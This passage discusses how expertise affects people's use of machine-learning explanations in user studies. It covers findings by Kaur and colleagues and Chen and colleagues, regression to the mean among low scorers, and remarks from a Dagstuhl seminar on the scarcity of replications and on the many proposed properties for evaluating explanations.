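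Whether crowd workers give different answers from experts depends on what the explanation requires them to know. Kaur and colleagues found that people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to release the model. Experience also had a weak negative correlation (−0.27) with confidence that the model was reasonable. A study of beginners would therefore probably have overstated how readily experienced data scientists accept a faulty model. However, some participants with years of practice also accepted the false charts.

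Chen and colleagues suggest that similar cases particularly help people who know little about a task. Their five weakest participants rose from 44% correct working alone to 53% with similar cases, but the whole group rose by about ten points, so these five gained no more than the average participant. People chosen for their low scores also tend to do better the next time, even without help.

None of these studies gave crowd workers and experts the same test, which would measure the difference between the two groups directly. The fraud analysts' results do show that expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit from explanations, because the analysts gained nothing significant from them in their own job.

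Repeating a study with different people would also show whether its result depends on who takes part, but Nava Tintarev of Maastricht University said at the Dagstuhl seminar that the field has few replications. She described a series of replications on systems that make recommendations to groups, and identified the baseline, the complexity of the task and whether each person sees every condition as design choices to consider. Another participant, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations across 160 publications, so two teams that test the same explanation on the same kind of people may still measure different things.
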